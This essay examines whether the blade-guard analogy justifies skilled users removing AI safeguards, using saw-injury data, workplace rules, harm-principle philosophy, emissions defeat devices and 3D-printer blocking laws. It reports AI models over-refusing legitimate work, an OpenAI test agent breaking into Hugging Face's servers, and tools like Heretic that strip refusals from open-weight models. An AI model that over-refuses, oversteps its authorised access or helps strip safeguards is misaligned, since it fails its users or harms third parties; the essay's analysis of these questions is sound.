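# Are AI Safeguards Like Blade Guards? Testing the Physical-Tool Analogy

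## The blade-guard argument and how to test it

A table saw has a circular blade that sticks up through a slot in a bench. The operator pushes wood into the blade by hand, and a cover called the blade guard keeps the operator's hands from touching it. Companies that make artificial intelligence (AI) models also put safeguards on their products. ChatGPT, for instance, will normally decline to explain how to build a bomb. The blade-guard argument is that because a skilled woodworker may take the guard off a saw, a skilled user may take the safeguards off an AI model.

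### Where the argument comes from

People who defend removing AI safeguards have mostly used other tools as analogies. In *Uncensored Models* (2023), the developer Eric Hartford argues that a toaster toasts when its owner wants and a car goes where its owner drives it. He writes, "My lighter burns what I want. My knife cuts what I want," and asks why a model running on its owner's computer should get to decide whether to answer a question. "This is about ownership and control," he writes. He ends the essay by holding users responsible for whatever they do with a model's output, just as they are for what they do with a knife, a car or a lighter.

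Hartford also argued that refusals get in the way of legitimate work, such as writing a novel with murderers in it, and that one company's idea of a proper answer reflects one culture among many. The essay concedes that chatbots serving the general public on the web should resist dangerous questions. In a follow-up, *GPT-4's rebuttal to Uncensored Models*, Hartford had OpenAI's GPT-4 argue both sides. GPT-4 objected that the toaster comparison fails because AI can affect a whole society. It also wrote, in the essay's defense, that societies let people drive and hold them to account when they break the rules, and could do the same with AI. Hartford judged the case for uncensored models stronger.

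Philipp Emanuel Weidmann wrote Heretic, a program that removes refusals from downloadable models, and gave the American broadcaster NPR a shorter version of the argument in May 2026. In NPR's report, published by Michigan Public as *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, he likens a model to a search engine and calls criminal use "a corollary of what AI models are: namely, tools". He also objects that a very small set of companies decides what is acceptable, and fears that power will become entrenched if only the powerful have unrestricted models.

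Neither of them mentions a saw, and neither rests the case on skill. Writers who do mention saws are mostly discussing craft. Reece (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who said that giving up programming because of language models (the systems behind chatbots) would be like giving up carpentry because of the table saw. The blog essay *AI agents are power tools* (2026) comes closer to the blade-guard argument. It compares AI programs that write code to a table saw and remarks in brackets that SawStop, a make of saw that won't cut off fingers, probably holds an analogy for AI guardrails, but it doesn't develop the idea. Smitelli's *Large Chainsaw Model* warns that most people have no training with a chainsaw and that AI companies are in effect handing chainsaws out. An older analogy uses the blade cover itself and favours leaving it on. Schneier on Security's *Security Lessons from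 a Power Saw* relays Lance Spitzner's praise for the cover on a mitre saw, which protects people without requiring them to do anything special, as internet security should.

The blade-guard argument combines the permission to remove safeguards, taken from Hartford's and Weidmann's tools, with the woodshop's skilled operator. It is easier to defend than Hartford's position because it applies only to skilled users.

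### What an AI safeguard is

An AI safeguard is any measure that stops a model from giving certain help or taking certain actions. Some safeguards are part of the model itself, held in its parameters, or weights, the very large set of numbers that developers adjust by training the model on examples. Some of those examples show harmful requests being refused, and the model learns to refuse similar ones. These trained refusals can be too broad. MINT Lab's *Evaluations of Model Judgment and Safety* (2026) describes an experiment in which Cameron Pattison, Lorenzo Manuali, Seth Lazar and colleagues asked 18 model configurations for help in getting round rules that had lost their authority, such as unjust or absurd ones. The models refused 75.4% of the time. In more than half of those refusals, the model engaged with the reason the rule had no authority but still refused. This suggests that some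 refusals protect nobody, although the cases were synthetic, so the figure doesn't measure how often real users meet the problem.

A filter is a separate program that checks what goes into a model or what comes out. IAPP's *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why* explains that filters are appealing because a company can update them without retraining the model and use one set for many purposes. But a filter that runs every time has to be fast and use little compute, so it often does little more than look for certain words. Claude Code, a programming agent from Anthropic, has a more elaborate filter. In its "auto mode", a second model reviews the agent's actions in the user's place. In manual mode, according to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, the agent stops and asks the user before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user can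 switch modes mid-session, so the provider (the company that trains a model or offers access to it) already lets people adjust a safeguard themselves.

An access limit keeps some people from using a model. Providers usually set these limits, but *Why AI poses a threat to the financial markets*, an interview from Germany's central bank, the Bundesbank, mentions that the US administration ordered Anthropic to block the rest of the world from the latest versions of its Mythos 5 model. Finally, a term of use is only a rule, so users can break it if they are willing to face the consequences. The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) gives the example of GitHub, a code-sharing site that forbids content directly supporting unlawful attacks but allows source code that could be used to develop malware, because it sees educational value in such code.

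Whether users can remove a safeguard themselves depends largely on who holds the model's weights, its trained parameters. ChatGPT's weights stay with OpenAI, so its users can only ask the company to lift a restriction or try to trick the model. Anyone can download, run and alter the weights of an open-weight model, which Hartford and many newspapers call "open-source". They can run it without the provider's filters and change the weights until it stops refusing, while the developer, as Michigan Public notes, has no idea how people are using it. For its open-weight GPT-OSS models, OpenAI tried leaving dangerous material out of the training data so that removing the safeguards would unlock less. Kawin Ethayarajh of the University of Chicago doubts that this is enough, and says in The Irish Times that such a model may be too "naive" to notice malicious use.

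### The premises

Set out in steps, the blade-guard argument looks like this:

1. An AI safeguard is like a blade guard. Each is a protective measure that a maker puts on a useful tool, and each can get in the way of legitimate work.
2. A skilled operator may remove a blade guard.
3. Therefore a skilled user may remove an AI safeguard.

The first premise has some support, since in one case safeguards stopped competent people from doing lawful and urgent work. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent undergoing a cybersecurity test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. According to West Virginia University (2026), leading American models then refused to help Hugging Face examine the attack, because their safeguards misclassified the malicious data in the logs as an attempt to write an attack. The company turned to a Chinese model, GLM-5.2.

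The second premise is that makers, employers and the law let skilled woodworkers take guards off. This is a factual claim, and if it is false, the argument fails whether or not AI safeguards resemble blade guards.

The step from the first two lines to the third is an argument by analogy. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013), by Paul Bartha, gives the general form: a source *S* resembles a target *T* in certain known respects, and *S* has a further feature *Q*, so *T* has *Q* too, or something similar. Here *S* is the guarded saw, *T* is the model with its safeguards, and *Q* is the skilled person's permission. The resemblance may give the conclusion some support or none, but it never makes the conclusion certain.

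### How to test an argument from analogy

Counting likenesses and subtracting differences doesn't measure an analogy's strength. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with an example from Peter Achinstein, in which "has the same colour as" among swans follows the same logical rules as "is congruent with" among line segments. Every swan has the same colour as itself; if one swan matches a second, the second matches the first; and if the second also matches a third, so does the first. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but that is no reason to infer that congruent line segments do. *Analogical reasoning as an inference scheme*, a journal article, makes the point generally: two things may share many properties without giving us reason to expect that they share a particular further one, unless we add a premise linking the shared properties to it.

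The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed in 1966 to lay an analogy out in two columns. For the saw and the model they might begin like this:

| | Saw with a blade guard | AI model with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Known likeness | Does useful work for a person | Does useful work for a person |
| Known likeness | Guard can hinder legitimate cuts | Safeguards can hinder legitimate requests |
| Known difference | Metal | Software |
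| Inferred likeness | Skilled operator may remove the guard | Skilled user may remove the safeguards |

Hesse called the relations between the columns horizontal and those within a column vertical. She thought a good scientific analogy must start from observable similarities. In the source column, the known features must also be causally linked to the feature we want to infer, and the target must not lack any essential part of that link. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers the last two requirements on the right track but too strict, because mathematicians make good arguments by analogy without causal links, and we can't tell which differences are essential until we know what the analogy is supposed to prove.

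Bartha's own 2010 method starts with the vertical relation. The advocate must state how the source's known features are connected to the conclusion, which Bartha calls the prior association. A critic can then check whether the target lacks anything that connection relies on. Bartha's term for such a lack is a critical disanalogy, and other differences don't matter.

British judges have reasoned in much this way. In 1932 the House of Lords held that a manufacturer of ginger beer owed reasonable care to a consumer who fell ill because of a dead snail in the bottle. The maker could foresee the harm, and the consumer had no chance to examine the contents first. A later court extended the principle to engineers whose careless repair caused a lift to fall. The principle did not apply when a defective crane injured a workman, because he could have inspected the crane and in fact knew about the defects.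 The reason for the first ruling was therefore missing, even though a crane looks far more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer does.

The metal in the table above is likewise a real but irrelevant difference between a saw and a model. Nobody lets a woodworker remove a guard *because* the saw is metal, and a plastic saw would raise the same question. This fits the definition in *Analogy*, an encyclopedia article by the psychologist Gentner (2025), where an analogy is the same system of relations holding across different things, whether or not the things themselves are alike.

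This can't be done mechanically, because nobody has yet found an acceptable formal rule for analogies. The philosopher John Norton argues that whether each one holds depends on particular facts. People may also disagree about the reason in the source case. Someone who thinks woodworkers may remove guards simply because they own their saws will look for different things in the AI case than someone who thinks it is because they are good at sawing.

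### Five conditions

The everyday argument for letting a skilled operator take the guard off a saw is roughly that the fingers at risk are the operator's own, and the operator knows how to keep them out of the way. It is also only one saw, it cuts only what somebody pushes into it, and anyone in the shop can tell that the operator isn't a beginner. Each of these reasons is a condition, and we can test whether the permission depends on it by imagining a saw for which it fails.

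The blade-guard argument depends on the condition that *the remover bears the harm*, since the fingers at risk are the operator's own. If the guard also stopped splinters from flying at the next bench, an operator who took it off would risk the eyes of a third party, someone who neither uses the tool nor agreed to its risks. Most people grant adults wide freedom to risk their own bodies, but not a neighbour's. GPT-4's objection to the toaster comparison, that AI can affect a whole society, concerns this condition.

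The argument also assumes that *skill lowers the risk*. If a blade shattered at random once in ten thousand cuts, whoever was at the saw, an expert would be no safer than a novice. One might still let both remove the guard, on the principle that adults may take chances, but expertise would no longer be a reason. In Smitelli's account, skill with a saw depends on feedback: a chainsaw "tends to growl before it bites", so an attentive operator notices a dull chain or a pinched blade and reacts, whereas AI gives no sign that anyone is misusing it. *The Chainsaw and the Prompt*, a parable about two novices, finds gradual feedback in the hand saw but not the chainsaw. Both pieces, though, treat feedback as what lets a person become good with a tool.

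The third condition is that *removal affects one machine*. If unscrewing one guard loosened the guard on every saw of that model, the expert would also be deciding for beginners in school workshops, whom the expert's skill would not protect. A person who alters an open-weight model can come close to this by posting the altered copy for others to download.

A table saw also stays in place and, as *AI agents are power tools* puts it, cuts "exactly where you guide it". Skill can replace a guard because a trained operator is present at every cut, so the permission to work without a guard depends on the tool not acting by itself. People who like the comparison disagree about how far AI meets this condition. *AI agents are power tools* argues that AI coding agents work as a table saw does. Teaching Upside Down's *Power Tools and the Assembly Line*, by a professor and hobby woodworker, accepts this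 for chatbots but not for agentic workflows, in which a model carries out long series of steps alone. It argues that these workflows are more like an assembly line, because their purpose is to take human hands off the work. Claude Code seems to fit either description, depending on whether a person or a second model approves its actions.

Finally, a rule that lets skilled users remove the guard requires that *skilled users can be told from others*. A foreman who has watched someone work for a year can do this. But in a public workshop where everyone wears a mask and claims twenty years' experience, the rule would in practice let anyone remove the guard. How much this matters depends on the first condition, because people who lie about their skill may injure themselves or third parties.

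When a condition doesn't hold for an AI safeguard, the saw analogy doesn't support removing that safeguard. Removing it may still be acceptable, but defending that requires another argument, such as Hartford's appeal to ownership.

### Two common errors

Some differences between AI and physical tools don't bear on who may remove a safeguard, though people who dislike an analogy tend to reject it for any difference at all. *If a hammer was like AI* (Axbom, 2023) lists what would be odd about a hammer that resembled AI. Its makers would have copied other people's designs without consent, it would use about a hundred times the energy of other tools (a figure Axbom admits is a provocation), and users could only subscribe to it, not own it. These may be good reasons to regulate AI companies, which is closer to Axbom's purpose, but who may remove a saw's guard doesn't depend on whether the saw's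 design was stolen or its factory was filthy. Axbom also says the hammer would estimate the user's aim and push for a different design, often without the user noticing. This difference is relevant to safeguards because it affects both the value of skill and the condition that the tool does not act by itself.

In *Stop saying that AI is just a tool*, Elavsky (2025) mixes the two kinds of difference in a single sentence about cars, writing that oil and gas are destroying the climate and that seat belts save lives whether or not someone is a good driver. Only the point about seat belts is relevant to who may remove a safety device, because it shows that even a skilled person can have reason to keep one.

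The opposite error is to accept an analogy because of any likeness, which is easy to do when both things are called tools. Weidmann calls AI models tools when defending unrestricted ones. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, also describes AI "as a tool", but one "that we can and should remain in control of". Both descriptions may be right, but we can't infer from either who may remove a safeguard. The law treated the lift and the crane differently even though both were machines.

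## Check the facts about blade guards

The blade-guard argument assumes that a skilled operator may remove a blade guard. This could mean that the rules allow it, or that skilled people can do it safely. Most of the US evidence on safety comes from the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC), the federal agency that oversees household products. From 2003 until 2025, the CPSC considered regulating table saws.

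### What the guard does and why it comes off

A table saw can cut a hand that touches the blade. The blade can also catch the wood and throw it back at the operator. This is called kickback, and it sometimes drags a hand into the blade. CPSC's *Table Saw Update* (2019) describes the safety devices that manufacturers fit to table saws. They include a blade guard and a splitter, a flat metal plate behind the blade that sits in the cut and keeps the two halves of the board from closing up and causing kickback. Until 2007, saws sold in the United States had the guard and splitter in a single unit bolted to the machine.

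Most cuts go all the way through the board, so the splitter can stand in the slot the blade has made. A dado is a groove that goes only partway through. The uncut wood above it would hit the splitter, so the operator has to remove the splitter, and on older saws the guard comes off with it. The same is true of a rabbet, a groove along the edge of a board.

Newer saws instead have a riving knife, a curved plate that does the splitter's job but stands no higher than the blade and moves up and down with it. The guard clips onto the knife and has to come off for cuts such as a dado, but the knife can stay on and keep protecting against kickback. A voluntary industry standard has called for this "modular" guard on new saws since January 2010.

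People also remove guards when the cut doesn't require it. CPSC's *Table Saw User Recruitment and Survey* lists the usual reasons: the guard blocks the view of the cut, gets in the way of the work or is hard to put back on.

Unlike a guard, a flesh-sensing brake acts only once a finger reaches the blade. SawStop saws, on sale since 2004, put an electrical signal on the blade. A finger changes the signal, and within milliseconds a brake stops the blade, which drops below the table. The operator gets a shallow cut instead of losing the finger. CPSC regards the brake as an addition to the guard, not a replacement for it. Wet wood and aluminum also conduct electricity and can set off the brake, so the operator can switch the system off to cut them. SawStop's saws turn it back on at the next start.

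### Who gets hurt

The most detailed survey of saw accidents, *Survey of Injuries Involving Stationary Saws* (Chowdhury and Paul, 2011), covers injuries from 2007 and 2008. It drew on the records of a national sample of 96 hospitals, which contained 2,991 cases that might involve a stationary saw. Interviewers completed 1,397 interviews, mostly by telephone and nearly always with the injured person. Of these cases, 862 involved table or bench saws. Weighted to represent the whole country, those 862 cases give an estimate of about 79,500 injuries over the two years, plus or minus 14,000.

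The operator was the victim in 95.7% of these cases. The other 4.3% included helpers and bystanders, but also people who were moving or repairing a saw. This is good evidence for the common belief that the fingers at risk are the operator's.

The saw had no guard on it in 65.7% of the injuries to operators. Somebody had removed the guard in three quarters of those cases, and in about a fifth the saw had never had one. Cuts that require removing the guard can't explain most of these cases. In 85.7% of the injuries, the operator was cutting along the length of the board, which can usually be done with the guard on. Fewer than 4% of the operators were using a dado blade or another special type.

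The injured people were 55 years old on average, and 76.7% had used the saw more than ten times in the previous year. That is a low threshold for expertise, but people with some practice clearly still get hurt. We can't tell from this figure whether practice lowers the risk of each cut, because people who saw often also have more chances to get hurt.

### Do experienced people leave the guard on?

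More experienced saw owners seem to remove the blade guard more often than less experienced ones. The research firm EurekaFacts found this pattern in 2015 when it interviewed 200 owners of saws with modular guards, in a survey published by CPSC (2016). 80% said that some circumstances require removing the guard. Asked how often they removed it, 14% said always, 17% often, 28% sometimes, 26% rarely and 16% never.

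This was a convenience sample. The researchers advertised on woodworking websites, on Craigslist and in shops for hobbyists, and paid each participant $50, so the percentages may not hold for saw owners in general. Still, the answers fit the blade-guard argument's premise that experienced woodworkers take guards off, though they don't show whether doing so is wise.

### Do the newer guards prevent injuries?

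The modular guard gives a clearer view of the cut and attaches without tools, which should make people more willing to use it. CPSC staff investigated table saw injuries from 2017 and estimated that 26,500 people went to emergency departments that year after touching the blade. About 17,800 of the injuries happened on saws made with the old guard and 3,200 on saws made with the modular one. The staff couldn't determine the guard type for another 5,200 or so. Based on the estimated number of each kind of saw in use, there were 60.8 injuries per 10,000 saws made with the old guard and 8.2 per 10,000 made with the modular one, a sevenfold difference.

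The Power Tool Institute, the manufacturers' trade group, took this as confirmation that the voluntary standard was working. But if the new saws were seven times safer, injuries should have fallen as the new saws replaced the old ones. *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (Federal Register, 2023) reports about 30,100 blade-contact injuries in 2010 and 30,000 in 2021, with no significant trend in between.

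CPSC never fully explained the contradiction. It pointed out that the 2017 study covered a single year, that many saws were of unknown type, and that people who buy newer saws may be more careful. The unknown saws can't fully explain it, because even if all of them had modular guards, the old saws would still appear nearly three times as dangerous. It also isn't clear that the new guard stays on more. Among injured users, the guard was off in 22 of 25 cases on the new saws and in 91 of 102 on the old ones.

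Plausible explanations include more careful owners and a bad estimate of how many saws were in use. CPSC used an estimate of 6.9 million saws in the 2017 study but later revised that year's figure to 8.2 million. By 2023, the agency had concluded that the voluntary standard had not reduced injuries.

### How much more dangerous is a saw without its guard?

The injury counts in the 2007–2008 survey can't by themselves show whether sawing without a guard is more dangerous, or by how much, because that also depends on how much sawing people do without one. Of the injuries in which an operator touched the blade, about 44,500 happened without a guard on the saw and 20,700 with one. If people do half of their sawing without a guard, sawing without one is about twice as dangerous. If they rarely remove the guard, the danger is much greater, because those 44,500 injuries came from a small amount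 of sawing. If they nearly always remove it, sawing without one may be no more dangerous.

Let *p* be the share of all sawing that people do without a guard. The risk without a guard, relative to the risk with one, is then

(44,500 ÷ *p*) ÷ (20,700 ÷ (1 − *p*)).

| Share of sawing done without a guard | Risk without a guard, compared with the risk with one |
|---|---|
| 30% | about 5 times as high |
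| 50% | about 2.1 times as high |
| 68% | the same |
| 80% | about half as high |

The break-even point is 68% because 68% of these injuries happened without a guard. Nobody knows the true value of *p*. Owners who tell an interviewer that they "sometimes" remove the guard don't say how many cuts they make without it. In 2019, CPSC staff proposed a survey of saw users to get better exposure data, but in 2023 the agency was still calculating risk per saw because it lacked adequate data on risk per cut.

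The 2017 study is more favorable to the guard. The guard was not in use in 88.9% of that year's blade-contact injuries. If people did half of their sawing without a guard, the risk of injury would be about eight times as high without it as with it. Even if they did 68% of their sawing without one, the risk would be nearly four times as high. This is some reason to think the guard helps, although the two studies collected their information differently.

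Even if we knew *p*, we couldn't tell whether skill can replace the guard, because people who cut without a guard may differ from those who use one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a guard halves everyone's risk. Beginners have 4 accidents per 100,000 cuts without it and 2 with it, while experts have 2 without it and 1 with it. If all the experts remove the guard and all the beginners keep it, both groups have 2 accidents per 100,000 cuts. The guard would look useless, even though removing it doubled each expert's risk.

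A fair test would compare accidents per cut for experts with and without the guard, and none of CPSC's studies does this. Skill may well lower the risk, since a good woodworker uses a push stick and knows what causes kickback. But these data don't support the much stronger claim that skill makes the guard unnecessary.

Personal experience doesn't support it much either. Hospitals treat roughly 35 blade-contact injuries a year for every 10,000 saws in use. At that rate, the owner of one saw has about an 87% chance of going forty years without such an injury. Many people who have worked without a guard for decades will therefore still have all their fingers, and many of them didn't need special skill to keep them.

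Skill doesn't seem to prevent every accident, judging by the accounts that injured people gave to Chowdhury and Paul's interviewers. One had done this kind of work for years without an accident before nearly severing the end of a little finger while cutting down a picture frame. Another had set up rollers to hold the board and was using a push stick, but reached over the blade and blamed "a mental lapse". A third man put his thumb into the blade while pushing away a cat that had jumped from a shelf. A guard is valuable to an expert largely because it doesn't depend on the operator's attention.

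### What the rules allow

No federal rule requires hobbyists to keep the guard on a saw at home. The modular-guard standard is voluntary and applies to manufacturers, and CPSC regulates products, not what owners do with them. This applies regardless of skill, so a beginner may take the guard off the day they buy their first saw.

Employers have much less freedom. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration's (OSHA) general machine-guarding rule, 29 CFR 1910.212, requires them to protect both the operator and other employees in the area. The woodworking rule, 29 CFR 1910.213, listed in the eCFR as *Woodworking machinery requirements*, is more specific. Every hand-fed table saw must have a hood that covers the blade and is strong enough to also protect the operator from flying splinters and broken teeth. Where a standard guard can't be used, as in cutting dadoes, the employer must provide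 jigs or featherboards to hold or guide the wood. A saw used for ordinary lengthwise cuts must also have a spreader, or splitter. If the spreader is removed to cut a dado, it must be put back immediately afterward.

So OSHA allows work without the usual guard only for certain cuts, regardless of the operator's experience. The premise that a skilled operator may remove a blade guard is mostly false in American workplaces. It is true in home workshops, but only because anyone may remove the guard there.

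Removing a guard can also affect who pays for an injury. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), an employer had cut a hole in the safety gate that came with a plastic-molding machine so that it could make beads on a cord, and a 17-year-old worker's hand went through the hole. New York's highest court held that a maker who sells a safe machine is not liable for defective design when somebody else substantially alters it, even if the maker could have foreseen the alteration.

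The same court limited that protection in *Liriano v. Hobart* (1998). A 17-year-old had lost a hand in a grocery store's meat grinder. Hobart had sold the grinder with a guard, but the guard was gone and the machine carried no warning against using it without one. The court held that a maker may still have a duty to warn of the dangers of alterations it can foresee. It added that a warning may be superfluous for someone who already knows of the specific danger. An expert's knowledge therefore matters here because it makes it harder for the expert to recover money from the maker.

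These are New York decisions, and the rules differ in other states. Even in New York, a maker hasn't given permission to remove a guard just because customers commonly do it, and the maker may still have to warn them.

### The flesh-sensing rule that CPSC withdrew

In 2003 the inventors of SawStop asked CPSC to require the kind of protection their saw offered. The agency proposed a rule in 2017 and a revised version in 2023. The revised rule would limit the cut to 3.5 millimeters when a test probe, standing in for a finger, moves into the spinning blade at one meter per second. A cut that deep usually heals with simple treatment, without surgery on nerves or arteries.

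CPSC estimated that about 49,000 people a year needed medical treatment after touching a table saw blade, at a total cost of $3.97 billion. More than two thirds of that was the value the agency put on pain and suffering. The rest was medical costs and lost work, some of which falls on insurers and employers, so the operator doesn't bear quite all of the harm. CPSC expected the rule's benefits to exceed the cost of the new saws by $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year.

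Most of the 437 comments on the 2017 proposal opposed it. Many woodworkers wanted the brake to be available, and some already owned a SawStop, but they thought adults should decide for themselves whether to pay for it. The price was a serious objection, because CPSC itself expected the cheapest saws to more than double, to $400 or more. Others warned that a brake would make people careless. CPSC replied that few people would be casual about touching a spinning blade, and that the brake would make injuries less severe for those who were.

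Opponents also feared a monopoly. SawStop held about 100 patents, and in January 2017 it won an order that kept a competing Bosch saw out of the country. CPSC answered in 2023 that the rule limited the depth of the cut but didn't require a particular method. By then another company, Felder, had a system that uses magnets to pull the blade down before a hand touches it. But Felder offered it only on a saw costing more than $25,000, and CPSC conceded that the existing suppliers might have considerable market power for a time. The fear of a monopoly was a strong reason not to require the brake at once, but a weaker reason never to require it, since licensing terms or expiring patents could have dealt with the problem.

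Under new leadership, CPSC announced in August 2025 that it was dropping the rule. CPSC's *Statement on the Withdrawal of Costly, Unsupported, and Anti-Competitive Rulemakings* (2025) objects in general terms to regulations that impose needless costs, restrict consumer choice or reduce competition. The formal withdrawal took effect on September 29, according to the Federal Register (2025), and any future rule would need a new proposal. The agency later listed the decision among its achievements, saying it had "prevented a would-be table saw monopoly".

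Consumer advocates were angry. *Consumer group blasts FTC for 'undermining table saw safety standards'*, by Adams, reports that the National Consumers League counted 4,000 amputations a year and said the brake prevents 70–90% of injuries. The League rejected the charge of monopoly, arguing that the rule favored no particular technology.

Some of the rule's opponents had proposed better training for saw users as an alternative, and many of them wanted it to be mandatory, with a certificate at the end. CPSC replied that it had no authority to require training of consumers. It also doubted that education could replace a physical safeguard, because education protects people only if they behave consistently, including when they are tired or under stress.

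## Check how physical safeguards that protect other people are treated

The guard on a table saw mostly protects the person using the saw, but some tools have safeguards that protect other people. Many chainsaws have a spark arrester, a small metal screen in the exhaust that keeps hot bits of carbon from starting a forest fire. A safeguard is user-protecting if its absence would mainly hurt the person using the tool, and third-party if its absence would mainly hurt other people. If the usual reason for letting woodworkers remove a guard is that they are risking their own fingers, that reason doesn't apply to the spark arrester, however skilled the logger is.

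### Risks to oneself and risks to others

The best-known argument for this distinction is the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's harm principle. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argues that society may force a competent adult to do something, or to stop doing it, only to prevent harm to others. Mill writes that "over his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign," so a person's own good isn't a sufficient reason to force him, though friends may warn and plead.

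Forcing people to be safe for their own good is called paternalism. Mill accepted it for children, and to some extent for adults who don't know what they are getting into. In his example, a passer-by may pull a man back from an unsafe bridge if there is no time to warn him, because the man doesn't want to fall into the river. But if the man knows that the bridge is dangerous and still wants to try it, Mill thought that others should let him.

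Expertise therefore matters in the case of the saw. An experienced woodworker knows what the blade can do, so taking the guard off is an informed choice. A beginner who has never heard of kickback is more like the man who doesn't know the bridge is unsafe.

Consent matters for the same reason when several people are at risk. Mill extended his principle to whatever adults do together with "free, voluntary, and undeceived" consent, so two woodworkers who both know the danger may share an unguarded saw. A customer who walks through the workshop hasn't agreed to the risk, and the operator can't consent for the customer, however well the operator knows how splinters fly. The operator's skill may make a splinter less likely to hit anyone, but then the operator has to show that the risk is small, not just say that it was freely chosen.

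One objection to Mill is that few risks affect only the person who takes them. A woodworker who loses a thumb may have children to support, and insurers and employers pay part of the cost. Mill replied that society may step in when people break a definite duty to others, as when a policeman is drunk on duty, but should tolerate more indirect harms for the sake of freedom. Many governments disagree and require seat belts or motorcycle helmets. So safeguards that protect the user and safeguards that protect others differ in degree, and laws don't consistently reflect Mill's principle. Mill also didn't think that harm to others always justifies a ban. For example, someone who wins a job harms the other applicants, but few people think the state should prevent that.

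### Emissions controls on diesel trucks

A modern diesel pickup has a filter that traps soot and a system that sprays a fluid into the exhaust to break down nitrogen oxides (NOx). A defeat device is a part or software that switches this equipment off, or lets the truck run normally after the equipment is removed. Owners buy defeat devices because they can add horsepower and improve mileage, but the added pollution reaches people downwind.

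The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Rudy's Performance Parts, Inc., and Aaron Rudolf Clean Air Act Settlement* reports tests in which removing a vehicle's emission controls raised its emissions tens or hundreds of times, depending on the pollutant. The nitrogen oxides in exhaust can cause asthma and chronic bronchitis, especially in children and the elderly.

The US Clean Air Act, as printed in govinfo's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare*, forbids "any person" from knowingly removing or disabling a vehicle's emissions controls, even after its sale to the final buyer. It also forbids making, selling or installing a part whose main effect is to bypass those controls, if the person knows or should know what the part is for. In 1970 the ban on removing controls covered only manufacturers and dealers. Congress extended it to repair businesses and fleet operators in 1977, and to ordinary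 owners in 1990.

The Act's exceptions depend on why somebody removes the device. A mechanic may take the device off to repair or replace it, or to reach another part, if it works properly afterward. An owner may convert a vehicle to a cleaner fuel if the vehicle still meets the standard. The EPA may exempt new vehicles for research, training or national security, among other purposes.

There is no exception for skilled owners, and it's hard to see what purpose one would serve. Skill with engines mostly makes it easier to remove the emissions controls. Even a skilled driver can't keep an altered truck's exhaust away from other people the way a skilled woodworker can keep their fingers away from an unguarded blade.

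The EPA's enforcement staff reviewed about five years of investigations into altered diesel pickups and found that owners and shops had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 trucks in a decade, about 15% of the diesel trucks originally certified with them (EPA, 2021). Over their lifetimes, these trucks will emit more than 570,000 tons of extra NOx, roughly a ton each, and 5,000 tons of extra soot and other particles. According to DieselNet, a trade publication, the EPA compared the effect on air quality to putting more than 9 million additional trucks on the road, or about sixteen for each altered truck. The count covers only the cases that the EPA investigated, so the true number may well be higher.

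In January 2026 Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told Justice Department prosecutors to file no new criminal charges over defeat devices and to drop the pending ones. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* reports that this could affect more than a dozen cases and more than 20 investigations. In his memo, Blanche cited consistent and fair prosecution and the best use of the department's resources. The department also said publicly that it wanted to avoid "overcriminalization of federal environmental law" and would still pursue civil cases "when appropriate" (Guillén, 2026, *DOJ ends criminal prosecutions of vehicle emissions 'defeat devices'*).

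The decision relied on a legal argument from the appeal of Tracy Coiteux, a body shop owner convicted of tampering. Coiteux's lawyers argued that a truck's onboard diagnostic software isn't something the Act "required to be maintained", so tampering with it is at most a civil offense. No appeals court had accepted this argument when Blanche issued the memo. According to CBS News, the EPA's career lawyers disagreed, writing that Congress wanted vehicles to meet the standards in everyday use, not only when new. Andy Mergen, a former appellate lawyer at the department, called the memo "essentially a confession of error" in a case the government had won at trial, and questioned whether the department had been rigorous enough in reaching that position. Two months before the memo, President Trump pardoned Troy Lake, a diesel mechanic who had served seven months in prison for disabling emissions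 controls. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who had asked for the pardon, called the prosecution "weaponized" but cited no evidence.

The argument is about whether tampering should be a crime as well as a civil offense. Neither Blanche nor Coiteux's lawyers based their case on the tamperer's skill or on who owned the truck. But the change could matter a great deal in practice, because a seller who risks only a civil penalty might treat it as a cost of doing business. Rudy's Performance Parts, a company in North Carolina, sold or installed more than 250,000 defeat devices between 2014 and 2019. Its civil penalty was $7 million, about $28 per device, and the EPA says it was that low because the company and its owner couldn't pay more. They also paid $3 million in criminal fines, and the owner received three years' probation.

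### 3D printers that refuse to print gun parts

Emissions controls work the same way whatever the driver is doing. But two new state laws would require a tool to check what its user asks for and sometimes refuse. That tool would be the closest physical equivalent of an AI model that declines a request.

A 3D printer builds an object from a digital design, usually in thin layers of plastic. Most people use one to make things like toys and spare parts, but it can also make parts for ghost guns, which have no serial number. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York*, cites federal figures showing that police recovered about 1,600 privately made guns in crimes in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. The figures don't show how many of these guns were made with printers.

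New York acted first, in a budget bill signed on May 27, 2026. The New York State Legislature's *S. 9005--C A. 10005--C* (2026) forbids anyone to sell or deliver a 3D printer in the state without "blocking technology". This technology must keep the printer from starting a job until an algorithm has checked the design and found that it wouldn't produce a gun or an illegal gun part. The law also covers computer-controlled machines that carve objects out of solid material.

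The ban on sales isn't in force yet. State agencies have 90 days to convene a group of experts, who have a year to recommend standards. The state then has nine months to write the rules, and the ban starts a year after that. If every step takes the full time allowed, the ban will start in about May 2029. If the experts decide that blocking isn't technically feasible, the state doesn't have to write rules until the experts change their minds.

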